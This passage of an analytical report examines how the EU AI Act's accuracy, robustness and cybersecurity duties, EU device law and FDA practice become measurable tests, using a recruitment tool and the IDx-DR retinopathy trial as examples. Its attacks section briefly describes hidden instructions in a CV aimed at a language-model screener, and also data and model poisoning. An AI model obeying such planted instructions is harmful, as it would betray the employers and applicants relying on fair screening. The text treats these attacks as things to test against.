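The word "consistently" leaves the more serious gap. Nolte and colleagues suggest that engineers could measure consistency by the variance of a metric over time. They add that random sampling makes some variation unavoidable and that the tolerable amount depends on context.

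Variance alone would be a poor test of consistency. It doesn't depend on the order of the scores, so it can't distinguish a steady decline from random fluctuation. If the recruitment tool gets 95% of decisions right in January and loses half a percentage point every month, ending the year at 89.5%, its twelve monthly scores have the same variance as they would in random order. Variance also counts an improvement as inconsistency, and it is zero for a tool that is equally bad every month. A more useful criterion is whether the score in each period stays at or above the level the provider has declared, after allowing for chance, and whether it shows a downward trend. The duty also covers robustness and cybersecurity, so testing those only once, before release, is not enough.

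### Benchmarks and guidance from the Commission

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission, not providers, to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other relevant metrics, in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking authorities. The recital behind it refers to EU law on weighing and measuring instruments, which is a slightly optimistic comparison. Legislators can set a maximum permissible error for a shop's scales because everybody agrees what a kilogram is, but experienced recruiters often disagree about which candidate deserves an interview.

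The Commission has shown little sign of progress on such benchmarks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that it was uncertain whether anyone was developing them or what form they would take. They also found no adopted standards, guidelines or case law that clarified the appropriate level of accuracy. By October one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and were still drafting the rest, including the standard on accuracy and robustness.

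Article 96 of the Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply Article 15, but it does not appear to have issued any. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, instead address which systems are high-risk. In the part on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission says that guidelines on meeting the requirements will follow, that its guidelines are not binding, and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the Commission must publish guidelines for makers of Annex I products by 1 August 2027. It must also publish guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties of Annex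 III providers begin.

For now, a provider that wants to use an existing benchmark as evidence has to argue that it is suitable. Paragraph 2 does not give any benchmark legal standing, and a good score creates no presumption of conformity.

### What the provider must declare

Paragraph 3 is the easiest part of Article 15 to check. It requires the instructions for use to state the system's levels of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics". Article 13 extends this to robustness and cybersecurity. In the wording Davenport reproduces, the instructions must give both the level that the provider confirmed by testing and the level that users can expect. They must also describe any conditions that the provider knows of, or could foresee, and that could change that level.

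A system's accuracy in a test can differ from the accuracy a buyer should expect. Suppose the recruitment tool got 95% right when the provider tested it on 5,000 applications to banks in Dublin. A hospital in Tallinn that buys the tool wants to know what to expect from its own applicants, many of whom will send scanned certificates in Estonian. If the provider knows, or could foresee, that scans or other languages lower the score, it has to say so, and a single percentage with no description of the test data isn't enough.

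A poor system is still unlawful if the provider declares its performance honestly, because paragraph 1 applies separately. But the deployer can hold the provider to the declared figures. Recital 74 urges providers to present these figures clearly and without misleading statements, so a provider would struggle to defend quoting only its most flattering metric, even if the figure is true.

The technical documentation, which the provider keeps for authorities and outside assessors, has to go further. Under Annex IV, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues set out, providers must list the metrics they used and justify why those metrics suit the system. They must also report both the overall expected level of accuracy and the level for the specific persons or groups on whom the system is meant to be used. The average can otherwise hide a great deal:

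| Applicants | Number | Correct decisions | Proportion correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in their first language | 9,000 | 8,730 | 97.0% |
| Writing in another language | 1,000 | 790 | 79.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,520 | 95.2% |

A provider that reports only the bottom row omits that one applicant in five from the smaller group gets the wrong decision. Annex IV does not require equal figures for all groups or specify how finely to divide people into groups. But once the provider documents the 79% figure, it has to explain under Article 9 why the remaining risk to those applicants is acceptable. The documentation must also record trade-offs, such as a decision to accept a slightly lower score on ordinary applications to reduce failures on scanned ones.

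### Errors and faults

Paragraph 4 covers robustness, which the Act also leaves undefined. The standardisation request doesn't define it either, and only requires CEN and CENELEC to cover everything in the paragraph. Systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise inside them or in their surroundings, in particular through contact with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, which can include backup and fail-safe plans.

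Nolte and colleagues distinguish robustness, covered by paragraph 4, from cybersecurity, covered by paragraph 5, by whether someone caused the problem on purpose. A two-column CV may confuse the software that extracts its text, so that a job title from one column ends up beside a date from the other, which is a robustness problem. An applicant who adds hidden white text on a white background stating that the candidate is outstanding is attacking the system, so that case falls under cybersecurity.

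Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance both to deliberate manipulation ("adversarial robustness") and to shifted or noisy data ("non-adversarial" or "natural" robustness). The Act's drafting history explains some of the confusion. The 2019 ethics guidelines that inspired the Act, written by the EU's expert group on AI, included resistance to attacks under "technical robustness". The Commission separated the two in its 2021 proposal, but Recital 27 of the final Act still uses the old meaning. A provider that cites a paper on "robust" models as evidence for paragraph 4 should therefore check what the researchers tested. If they tested only attacks, the evidence belongs under paragraph 5.

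The distinction is more useful for filing evidence than for designing tests. Invisible text in a CV can also be a harmless leftover from a template, and the tool receives the same input either way, so it makes sense to test that input once and record the result under both paragraphs.

Nolte and colleagues also stress that Article 15 applies to systems, whereas most research tests models. The recruitment tool consists of a text extractor, a model, a screen that shows the recruiter the result, and perhaps a database. They conclude that a provider must assess each component separately and combine the results, partly because paragraph 5 names several components that may need protective measures, such as training data and pre-trained parts.

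Combining accuracy figures for separate components can mislead. If a CV-screening tool's text extractor garbles 5% of CVs and its model is right on 95% of clean ones, multiplying gives about 90% accuracy for the whole tool, assuming that every garbled CV leads to a wrong decision. But a model that rejects whatever it cannot read will be right about most garbled CVs by luck, because most applicants are rejected anyway, and wrong about every good candidate among them. Only a test of the complete tool, from uploaded file to displayed decision, can reveal this, though component tests still help locate the cause. The provider can't count on the model's supplier to have tested for robustness, since the Act imposes no robustness duty on general-purpose models as such.

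Testers usually measure robustness by comparing a system's score on ordinary data with its score on altered data, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a system can look more robust under one metric than another. Suppose a tool screens CVs from 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom are suitable. With ordinary CVs, it finds 90 of the suitable applicants and wrongly invites 90 others. With scanned CVs, it finds only 60 and wrongly invites 72 others. The proportion of correct decisions falls from 90.0% to 88.8%, while sensitivity, the proportion of suitable applicants found, falls from 90% to 60%. A provider could truthfully report a drop of about one percentage point in accuracy without disclosing that the tool misses 30 more suitable applicants when CVs are scanned.

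### Feedback loops

Under paragraph 4, providers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

A recruitment tool can get into a feedback loop. It underrates people with career breaks, so the employer interviews and hires few of them. The tool then learns from the performance reviews of those hired, which contain almost nothing about people with career breaks, so the next version has no evidence that would correct the low rating. The tool's measured score may look excellent throughout, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. To detect the problem, the employer would have to interview a small random share of the applicants the tool rejects, or the provider would have to simulate several rounds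 of learning on data where everyone's outcome is known.

A system that no longer learns can also be part of a feedback loop. Nolte and colleagues give the example of film recommendations that gradually change what viewers like. Similarly, once applicants discover which phrases a fixed recruitment tool favours, they all start using them, and the phrases can no longer be used to distinguish good candidates from bad. The special rule in paragraph 4 does not cover such systems. Nolte and colleagues argue that paragraph 1 may still cover them, because such a loop can lower accuracy over time. That must be right, because otherwise the requirement in paragraph 1 that systems perform "consistently" would be meaningless.

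### Attacks

Under paragraph 5, systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must deal with the following threats in particular:

| Term in the Act | What the attacker does | Example for the recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulates the training data | Plants fake records of successful employees from one university |
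| Model poisoning | Manipulates a pre-trained component | Uploads a doctored language model that the provider then builds in |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Crafts an input that makes the model err | Hides an instruction in a CV |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts training data or the model itself | Recovers other applicants' details through repeated queries |

The list ends with "model flaws", which are not attacks and have no settled definition in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues read the term as flaws that make an attack possible, which fits the context.

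They also propose treating a vulnerability as specific to AI, and so covered by this list, if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with fixed rules written by people. A stolen administrator's password works against either kind of software, so it is an ordinary security problem. The CV with invisible text is harder to classify. A hidden instruction to rank the candidate first would fool only a language model, but hidden keywords would also fool a simple keyword filter. The test therefore puts two versions of the same trick in different categories, though this matters little because the general duty in paragraph 5 covers both.

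A system can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through two other EU laws, but accuracy and robustness have no similar route. The EU's 2026 amendment confirms that a system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets the conditions there. Certification under the older Cybersecurity Act can have a similar effect. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Cybersecurity Act counts accidents as threats, while the AI Act treats them as a matter of robustness. A certificate might therefore cover some accidental faults. Relying on it for paragraph 4's robustness requirements would still be unwise, because the AI Act gives the certificate effect only for cybersecurity.

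### Whether robustness is the stricter duty

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, but paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues resolve the conflict by treating paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its specific meaning for robustness. On this reading, only the highest possible resilience is appropriate. Since paragraph 5 requires systems only to be "resilient" against attacks, they infer that the duty is stricter for robustness than for cybersecurity. They suggest this is because providers have more control over accidental faults than over attackers.

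The wording gives them some support, since paragraph 4 expressly requires organisational measures and paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones. But "as resilient as possible" can also be read as the weaker requirement, just as someone who promises to be as punctual as possible promises less than someone who promises to be punctual. On that reading, paragraph 4 imposes a duty of effort and paragraph 5 a duty of result, although paragraph 5 softens its duty by referring to measures that suit the risks.

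The argument from control is only partly convincing, because a provider has no more power over a hospital's ageing scanner than over a dishonest applicant. Attackers differ from scanners because they adapt, studying the tool's defences and looking for a way round them. A provider can therefore test thoroughly for bad scans but not for new attacks.

"As possible" also cannot mean maximum resilience regardless of the effect on other requirements. Nolte and colleagues themselves include the state of the art, acceptable residual risk and the balancing of requirements when they describe how to set the level. Some researchers have found that making a model more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary data, while others think that the two can improve together. If greater robustness does lower a given system's accuracy, a literal duty to maximise robustness would force its provider to give up accuracy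 without limit, which is surely not the purpose of Article 9(4).

Their reading is more persuasive as a rule about evidence. For accuracy, a provider can set a justified threshold and show that the system reaches it. For robustness, it should also show which further safeguards it considered, the benefits and drawbacks of each, and why it left them out. A recruitment tool that passes its threshold on scanned CVs could still be challenged if a cheap, well-known fix, such as sending every poor scan to a human, would have halved the remaining errors. It is hard to predict whether a court would also rank robustness above cybersecurity, and a provider has little reason to plan its tests around the answer.

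### Article 15 as a list of test questions

| Words of the Act | Question that a test can answer |
|---|---|
| "appropriate level" of accuracy (Articles 15(1), 8 and 9) | On cases drawn from every use that the provider describes or advertises, does the system reach a threshold that the provider fixed in advance and justified by the remaining risk and by good practice? |
| "perform consistently" throughout the lifecycle (Article 15(1)) | In each period, and after each update, does the score stay at or above the declared level, allowing for chance, with no downward trend? |
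| "benchmarks and measurement methodologies" (Article 15(2)) | If the provider relies on a benchmark, how closely do its cases and scoring match the intended purpose? |
| "levels of accuracy" and "relevant accuracy metrics" declared (Articles 15(3) and 13) | Does someone else who repeats the test under the stated conditions get the declared figures, and how far do the figures change in the circumstances that the provider lists? |
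| Accuracy for specific persons or groups (Annex IV) | What is the score for each group on whom deployers will use the system, and how many cases does it rest on? |
| "errors, faults or inconsistencies" (Article 15(4)) | How much does each kind of error increase when testers feed the complete system damaged, unusual or contradictory inputs? |
| "as resilient as possible" (Article 15(4)) | Which available safeguards would reduce that increase further, and what would they cost in money or in accuracy? |
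| "backup or fail-safe plans" (Article 15(4)) | When testers switch off a component, does the system stop safely or hand over to a backup, and how many wrong outputs reach users first? |
| "feedback loops" (Article 15(4)) | After several rounds of learning from its own results, does the system make more errors than a copy that learned from complete data? |
| Attempts by "unauthorised third parties" (Article 15(5)) | What share of attacks succeeds, for an attacker with stated knowledge, access and time, and how many of them does the provider notice? |

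## What medical device rules require

Medical device law comes closer than the GDPR or the AI Act to specifying what a manufacturer must measure. Regulators were assessing thermometers and blood tests long before anyone sold diagnostic AI, and the rules still use laboratory terms. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR, 2017/745) covers most devices, including software that reads scans or photographs of a patient. The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR, 2017/746) covers tests on blood, tissue and other samples, and the software that interprets them.

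Annex I of each regulation first requires a device to achieve the performance its manufacturer intends. It also requires the benefits to patients to outweigh the remaining risks, so a manufacturer cannot comply merely by promising little. Under Annex XIV of the MDR, the clinical evaluation plan must list the parameters for judging whether that balance is acceptable, given the state of the art in medicine. In effect, the manufacturer has to propose an acceptance threshold before it has the results.

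### Accuracy with stated limits

Section 15 of the MDR's Annex I requires diagnostic and measuring devices to provide "sufficient accuracy, precision and stability" for their intended purpose. "Precision" here means how closely repeated measurements agree. The manufacturer must also state the limits of accuracy.

A stated limit of accuracy is easy to interpret for a measuring device. Suppose software measures nodules on lung scans, and its manufacturer states that the measurements are accurate to within 2 mm. A radiologist who sees a measurement of 8 mm in January and 9 mm in June knows that the nodule may not have grown.

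Software that gives a yes-or-no answer has no such margin in millimetres, and the MDR does not define "limits of accuracy" for it. The nearest equivalents are sensitivity and specificity, each with a confidence interval, for a stated group of patients and stated equipment. "Stability" also needs translating, because software does not wear out, but its results can change when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients.

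Section 17, which deals directly with software, requires "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with the intended use, and measures to limit the harm if a single fault occurs. Ordinary software is almost always repeatable, since it gives the same answer for the same image every time. Repeatability becomes a real constraint for a device built on a text generator, which may give different answers to the same question.

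### The diagnostics regulation's list of metrics

Section 9.1 of the IVDR's Annex I goes further and lists specific metrics. It divides them into analytical performance, which is how well the test measures what is in the sample, and clinical performance, which is how well the result corresponds to the patient's condition.

| Metric named in the IVDR | What it describes |
|---|---|
| **Analytical performance** | |
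| Analytical sensitivity | How strongly the reading responds to a small change in the substance |
| Analytical specificity | Whether the test responds only to the substance it is meant to detect |
| Trueness, precision, and accuracy as the result of both | Closeness to the reference value, and agreement between repeats |
| Limits of detection and quantitation | The smallest amounts that the test can detect and can measure |
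| Measuring range and linearity | The range over which the test works, and whether readings rise in proportion to the amount |
| Cut-off | The value that separates a positive from a negative result |
| **Clinical performance** | |
| Diagnostic sensitivity and specificity | The shares of affected and unaffected people whom the test classifies correctly |
| Positive and negative predictive value | The shares of positive and of negative results that are right |
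| Likelihood ratio | How much a result raises or lowers the odds that the person has the condition |
| Expected values | The readings to expect in healthy and in affected people |

The analytical half also covers how staff collect and handle samples, and substances that could interfere with the reading.

A test can measure a substance accurately and still be poor at identifying who has a disease. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and emergency departments measure it to look for heart attacks. A laboratory analyser may measure troponin almost perfectly. But people with chronic kidney disease often have raised troponin without a heart attack, so the same analyser would produce many false alarms in a ward full of kidney patients, and measuring troponin more accurately would not prevent them.

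"Sensitivity" therefore has two meanings in the same section of the regulation. Anyone who reads "sensitivity 99%" in a diagnostics file needs to check which half of the list it comes from, because only diagnostic sensitivity is the share of real positive cases that a test finds.

The listed metrics are required only "where applicable", so not every test needs all of them. But Annex XIII, as quoted by BSI, the British standards and certification organisation, requires manufacturers to demonstrate analytical performance for every parameter on the list unless they can justify leaving one out.

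For class D tests, the riskiest, the European Commission has issued "common specifications" that set minimum values as well as naming metrics. Screening tests for HIV antibodies, for example, need a specificity of at least 99.5%. The Commission can do this because the question is narrow, laboratories agree on how to establish the true answer, and many manufacturers make tests for the same purpose, but few AI systems meet all three conditions.

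### Three layers of evidence for software

The MDR has no list like the IVDR's. The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities agree on guidance, partly filled this gap in 2020 with a document on the clinical evaluation of software. In it, the group asks for three kinds of evidence, which correspond to the scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance it later described for in vitro tests (Medical Device Coordination Group, 2022).

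The first AI system that the US regulator allowed to diagnose without a doctor's review can illustrate all of them. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) provides the evidence for it.

*Valid clinical association* means that the software's output has an accepted link to the medical condition. The retinopathy system looks for small bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, which eye doctors have long treated as signs of the disease. A manufacturer can often establish this link from published research. This is harder when a model predicts illness from patterns nobody has named, and its manufacturer may need a new study.

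*Technical performance* means that the software reliably produces the intended output from its input. An earlier version, almost identical to the one in the trial, had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. The experts who supplied the correct answers for that set looked at the same photographs as the software.

*Clinical performance* means that the output is clinically useful for the intended patients in the intended setting. In the trial, staff in ordinary doctors' offices took the photographs, and sensitivity was 87.2%.

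Abràmoff and colleagues expected the ten-point drop and give several reasons for it. The office staff had only four hours of training, so their images were worse. The reference images covered more than twice as much of the retina, so experts could find disease outside the area the software analyzed. The trial also enrolled patients as they came, whereas laboratory collections tend to contain clearer cases. A benchmark on stored images would not have reflected these effects of real use and a stricter reference.

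### The American route

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also judges a device against its intended use, the American counterpart of intended purpose.

The amount of evidence the FDA requires depends on the device's route to market. Most devices go through 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. Equivalence allows quick decisions, but it is a relative standard, so a new device can meet it by matching a mediocre older one.

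In either case, the FDA expects the manufacturer to set acceptance criteria before the test. Companies can discuss these criteria with the agency in advance, as the developers of the retinopathy system did. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends test data that are independent of the training data, confidence intervals around the results, separate results for relevant groups of patients, and a plan for monitoring performance after release.

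In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that advises health professionals, widening the range of products it does not actively regulate. Companies with such products may not have to pass an FDA performance review. Congress excluded software that analyses medical images from this exemption by statute.

**Change plans.** A manufacturer normally needs a new review for any change to a cleared model that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve such changes in advance, in a "predetermined change control plan". Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, a plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

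Suppose the maker of a retinopathy system wants it to work with a second camera. In the plan, the company names the camera and states how many patients staff will photograph with both cameras, how engineers will retrain the software, and what sensitivity and specificity the new version must reach. The company can release the update under the plan, without going back to the FDA, only if the new version meets every target. A change that would alter the intended use, such as detecting glaucoma as well, needs a new submission.

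This arrangement suits machine learning because the pass mark stays the same when the model changes. But a company that tries twenty versions on the same 500 patients may find one that passes by luck, so a careful plan also limits how often the company can use the test data and specifies when it must collect more.

The AI Act has a narrower version of the same idea. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning after release does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first conformity assessment.

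### How the retinopathy trial set and met its goals

The company IDx made IDx-DR, which its successor now sells as LumineticsCore, according to Digital Diagnostics' *Pivotal trial results behind the FDA’s first ever clearance* (2018). The system was intended for adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices in the United States enrolled 900 such adults in its pivotal trial.

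The investigators first defined a positive case as "more than mild" retinopathy, meaning a level of 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or swelling at the centre of the retina, in at least one eye. This threshold follows medical practice, since American guidelines tell patients below it to come back in a year and recommend that those above it see a specialist about possible treatment. An error in the trial therefore corresponds to wrong advice about what the patient should do next.

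They then needed a better source of correct answers than the system's own photographs. Certified photographers took wide-angle, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote without seeing the software's output.

IDx paid for the study, and its lead author, Michael Abràmoff, is a director and shareholder of the company, so the study's safeguards are important. An outside contractor locked the software before the first patient arrived, kept the results in escrow and denied IDx access until the data were final. The investigators planned the analysis in advance and did not look at results halfway through.

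The trial would succeed only if both sensitivity and specificity passed.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Level that the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Higher level used as the goal | 85% | 82.5% |
| Raw result | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Result under the planned analysis | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Worst case for 40 people without a reference grading | 80.7% (76.7–84.2%) | 89.8% (85.9–92.7%) |

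According to the paper's abstract, the system exceeded its goals, including a sensitivity of "more than 85%". The estimate of 87.2% is above 85%, but the interval reaches down to 81.8%, so the trial did not prove a sensitivity above 85%. According to the paper's methods, the trial was designed to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, and it did so comfortably. For specificity, the whole interval lies above both the stated goal and the level the trial was designed to rule out. Readers of such a result need to know whether a stated goal applies to the estimate or to the lower end of the interval, a choice that a later section discusses.

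The two goals also reflect a judgement about harm. Abràmoff and colleagues call sensitivity the safety criterion, because a patient whose disease is missed may lose their sight, while a false alarm leads to an eye examination, not treatment. They add that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. Many patients would otherwise have had no test, so a sensitivity of 85% is easier to defend than it would be in an eye hospital.

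**People without a result.** Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 73 are missing from the main figures. Forty had no complete reference grading. The investigators recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about every one of them, which gave the worst case in the table. Even then, both intervals stayed above the levels the trial had to rule out, though sensitivity fell below the 85% goal.

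For the other 33, the software reported that the images were not good enough, even after repeated attempts and eye drops to widen the pupils. The paper accounts for these people with a third metric, "imageability", which is the share of patients for whom the system produces a result. It was 96.1%. Ten of the 33 had the disease, and whether they count as missed depends on what the doctor's office does next. If it sends everyone with unusable images to a specialist, the ten are not missed. If it sends them home, sensitivity is 173 out of 208, or 83%.

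The people without results also differed from those with results. Nearly half had a cloudy lens, or one that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of those with results. Black participants made up 28% of the people with results and 47% of those without. The paper reports no significant difference by race between the two groups, but a gap this large in the share of Black participants would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand samples. Among the people with results, the investigators found no significant effect of race on sensitivity or specificity, but this doesn't show whether the system is equally likely to give everyone a result.

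Partway through the trial, the investigators began to seek out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar because they were not finding enough people with the disease. This raised the share of positive cases. Of the 500 people with results who joined in the ordinary way, 97 (about 19%) had the disease, compared with 32% of the 319 whom the investigators sought out. The planned analysis corrected specificity for this, raising it from 89.5% to 90.7%.

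Positive predictive value needs a similar correction. It was 73% in the whole sample, where 173 of 238 positive results were correct. At the ordinary share of 19%, it would be about 69%. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, it would be about 51%, so about half of the patients referred would not need it. The likelihood ratio, another metric on the IVDR's list, is 0.872 / 0.093, or about 9.4, in all three settings. A clinic that knows how common the disease is among its own patients can use this ratio to calculate its own positive predictive value.

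**Findings outside the intended use.** Twenty-six people had deposits or thinning in the retina that can signal another disease, macular degeneration. The software flagged half of them, but only by accident, because it was not designed to detect that disease. The trial does not count the missed cases as errors. A result of "not detected" could still mislead a patient who takes it to mean that the eye is healthy, so the wording of the result matters almost as much as the metric.

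### What followed the first authorisation

The FDA authorised the system in April 2018 and created a new legal category for it, "retinal diagnostic software device". The rule for that category requires manufacturers to report sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive value, with a confidence interval for each. They must also test under the expected conditions of use and show how far results vary with the operator and the camera. The rule sets no minimum score, but it is a reasonable model for turning a vague duty into measurements.

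Later retinopathy systems could use the first one as the product to match. Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy* reports that one of them, EyeArt, detected the presence and severity of the disease in 97% of the eyes analysed. That figure covers all the eyes analysed, not only the diseased ones, so it is not a sensitivity and can't be compared with the 87.2% to decide which system is better.

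By the end of 2025, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, most of them for radiology and most of them cleared as equivalent to an earlier product. Few were supported by a trial like this one. Other countries may also rely on the FDA's decisions. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* describes draft British rules that would let UK assessors build on an assessment from the United States, Canada or Australia.

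### Devices built on generative models

The retinopathy system has two possible answers, apart from a request for better images, while a text generator has too many to list. Regulators have so far dealt with this mainly by asking what the product is for. In both the EU and the US, a general chatbot is not a medical device merely because people ask it about their symptoms. If a company builds a tool on the same model and offers it to diagnose or treat patients, the tool can be a device, and the company is responsible for its performance.

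The FDA discussed generative AI devices with its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, in November 2024. The difficulties discussed included invented statements, the very wide range of possible inputs, and manufacturers' limited knowledge of models that other companies train. A year later the committee considered mental health chatbots, using the hypothetical example of one that doctors prescribe to adults with depression. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health by then.

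Neither the MDR nor the IVDR has separate performance rules for generative models, so existing terms have to be interpreted to cover them. Testers can measure "repeatability" by running each case many times and reporting how often the medical advice changes, ignoring changes in phrasing. The other requirements are easier to test when the intended purpose is narrow. If the purpose is "drafts a discharge letter from the patient's record, for a doctor to check", a tester can count errors such as wrong doses and omitted allergies, whereas "answers health questions" sets no natural limit on what to test.

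Change plans are a particular problem for a company that rents its model from a supplier, because it can hardly promise the FDA which changes it will make if the supplier can suddenly replace the model. The company needs a contract that keeps the version fixed, or at least gives it enough notice of changes to repeat its tests.

### Where device law and the AI Act overlap

An AI-based device is high-risk under the AI Act if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if device law requires an outside assessor. That covers most diagnostic software. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only a narrow group, such as certain devices in the lowest risk class, may not be high-risk. Manufacturers of high-risk devices will have to comply with both the AI Act and device law from 2 August 2028.

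| | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Level of accuracy | "Sufficient" for the intended purpose | "Appropriate" |
| What the maker must state | Limits of accuracy | Metrics, levels, and circumstances that may affect them |
| Faults | Limit risk and loss of performance after a single fault | "As resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies |
| Systems that learn from their own results | No specific rule | Measures against feedback loops |
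| Accuracy for particular groups | No separate figure expressly required | Expected level for each group on whom the system is meant to be used |

A good trial would cover most of both columns. The retinopathy study, for instance, could supply the accuracy figures for either law. It would not fully cover the last two rows or robustness, because it tested a locked system with only one camera.

The overlap may not last. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the device regulations in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as COM(2025) 1023. An evaluation had found that the regulations cause unnecessary costs and delay patients' access to devices, according to Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the Parliament's research service. The proposal would also move devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I.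 Products in Section B are exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, unless the Commission adds equivalent requirements to the law for that product. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) noted in January that no such rules had been drafted.

Other parts of the proposal would affect evidence directly. The European Commission wants notified bodies and manufacturers to agree on predetermined change control plans where appropriate, much as in the US. The proposal would also put some software in a lower risk class and let more manufacturers show safety and performance without clinical data. This last change is questionable for diagnostic software, because only a clinical study could have shown how much lower the retinopathy system's sensitivity was outside the laboratory.

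The European Parliament tried to make the same move from Section A to Section B sooner, through the separate amendment of the AI Act. According to Medical Device Network, it voted for the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of rules, and MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, acknowledges that the Council prevailed. The compromise, which Parliament approved in June, kept devices in Section A, with the 2028 starting date and the Commission's power to limit duplicate requirements.

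### The arguments over the revision

The industry argues that device law already provides sufficient checks on AI in medical devices. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists find cancer. Its maker must already demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety over its lifetime, and the association says a separate procedure for the AI component would add no meaningful check. It makes the same point about glucose monitors, in which the AI's risk is inseparable from the device's.

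The point about risk is a good one, because a patient who injects too much insulin after a wrong reading suffers the same harm whether the sensor or the algorithm failed. The point about a separate procedure is weaker, because the device's own conformity assessment will also cover the AI Act's requirements. Manufacturers will still have more to prove. How much of this is duplication varies by row in the table above. A second accuracy figure adds little, but a figure for each group of patients may add a lot.

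Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, which three academics wrote in March 2026, opposes the Parliament's attempt to move medical devices to Section B. It argues that the move would replace existing requirements with ones that the Commission might write later, on no fixed timetable. It also argues that device law does not fully address biased training data or unequal results between groups, and that device law concentrates on manufacturers, whereas the AI Act also places duties on the hospitals that use a system.

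The argument about hospitals seems the hardest to answer. A manufacturer can test its software in ten clinics, but it cannot know that an eleventh has a badly adjusted camera. The argument about bias is less clear-cut, because a device regulator can require separate results for each group, and the FDA's draft guidance recommends them. But under the MDR, much would depend on what each notified body asks for.

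Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 to adopt its position on the revision. The same day the TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical testing organisations, complained that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety. It warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn fees as notified bodies for medical devices, so they have a commercial interest in more testing. The warning still has substance, because the proposal would both reduce outside checks and loosen the demand for clinical data.

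The committee's vote does not change the law, and the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. Clinical studies take years to plan and run, so a manufacturer that wants to sell a new device after August 2028 cannot wait for that agreement. The least expensive precaution is to record from the start each patient's group, the camera or scanner used, and every case in which the system gave no result, because those details are hard to recover after the trial.

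## How standards bodies define accuracy, error and robustness

The terms "trueness" and "precision" in the EU's diagnostics regulation come from laboratory measurement, where chemists need to know how far a reading may be from the true value. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, published jointly by the main international measurement bodies, defines the terms, and ISO 5725, a multi-part standard, explains how to quantify them. The standards on software and AI developed separately and use some of the same words with different meanings, so a test report that quotes "accuracy according to ISO" is incomplete unless it names the standard.

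### Error as the difference between two values

In the vocabulary, a measurement error is the measured value minus a reference value. If a workshop machines a plastic model of a lung nodule to 10.0 mm and software measures it at 10.4 mm, the error is +0.4 mm.

Part of an error is usually systematic, meaning that it stays the same or changes predictably across repeated measurements. The rest is random. Trueness concerns the systematic part, and testers express it as bias, the average reading minus the reference value. Measurement precision concerns the random part, and testers usually express it as a standard deviation. Accuracy in this tradition covers both parts but is not expressed as a number, so testers can call one measurement more accurate than another but cannot say that it has "an accuracy of 95%".

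Suppose two programs each measure five scans of the plastic nodule.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
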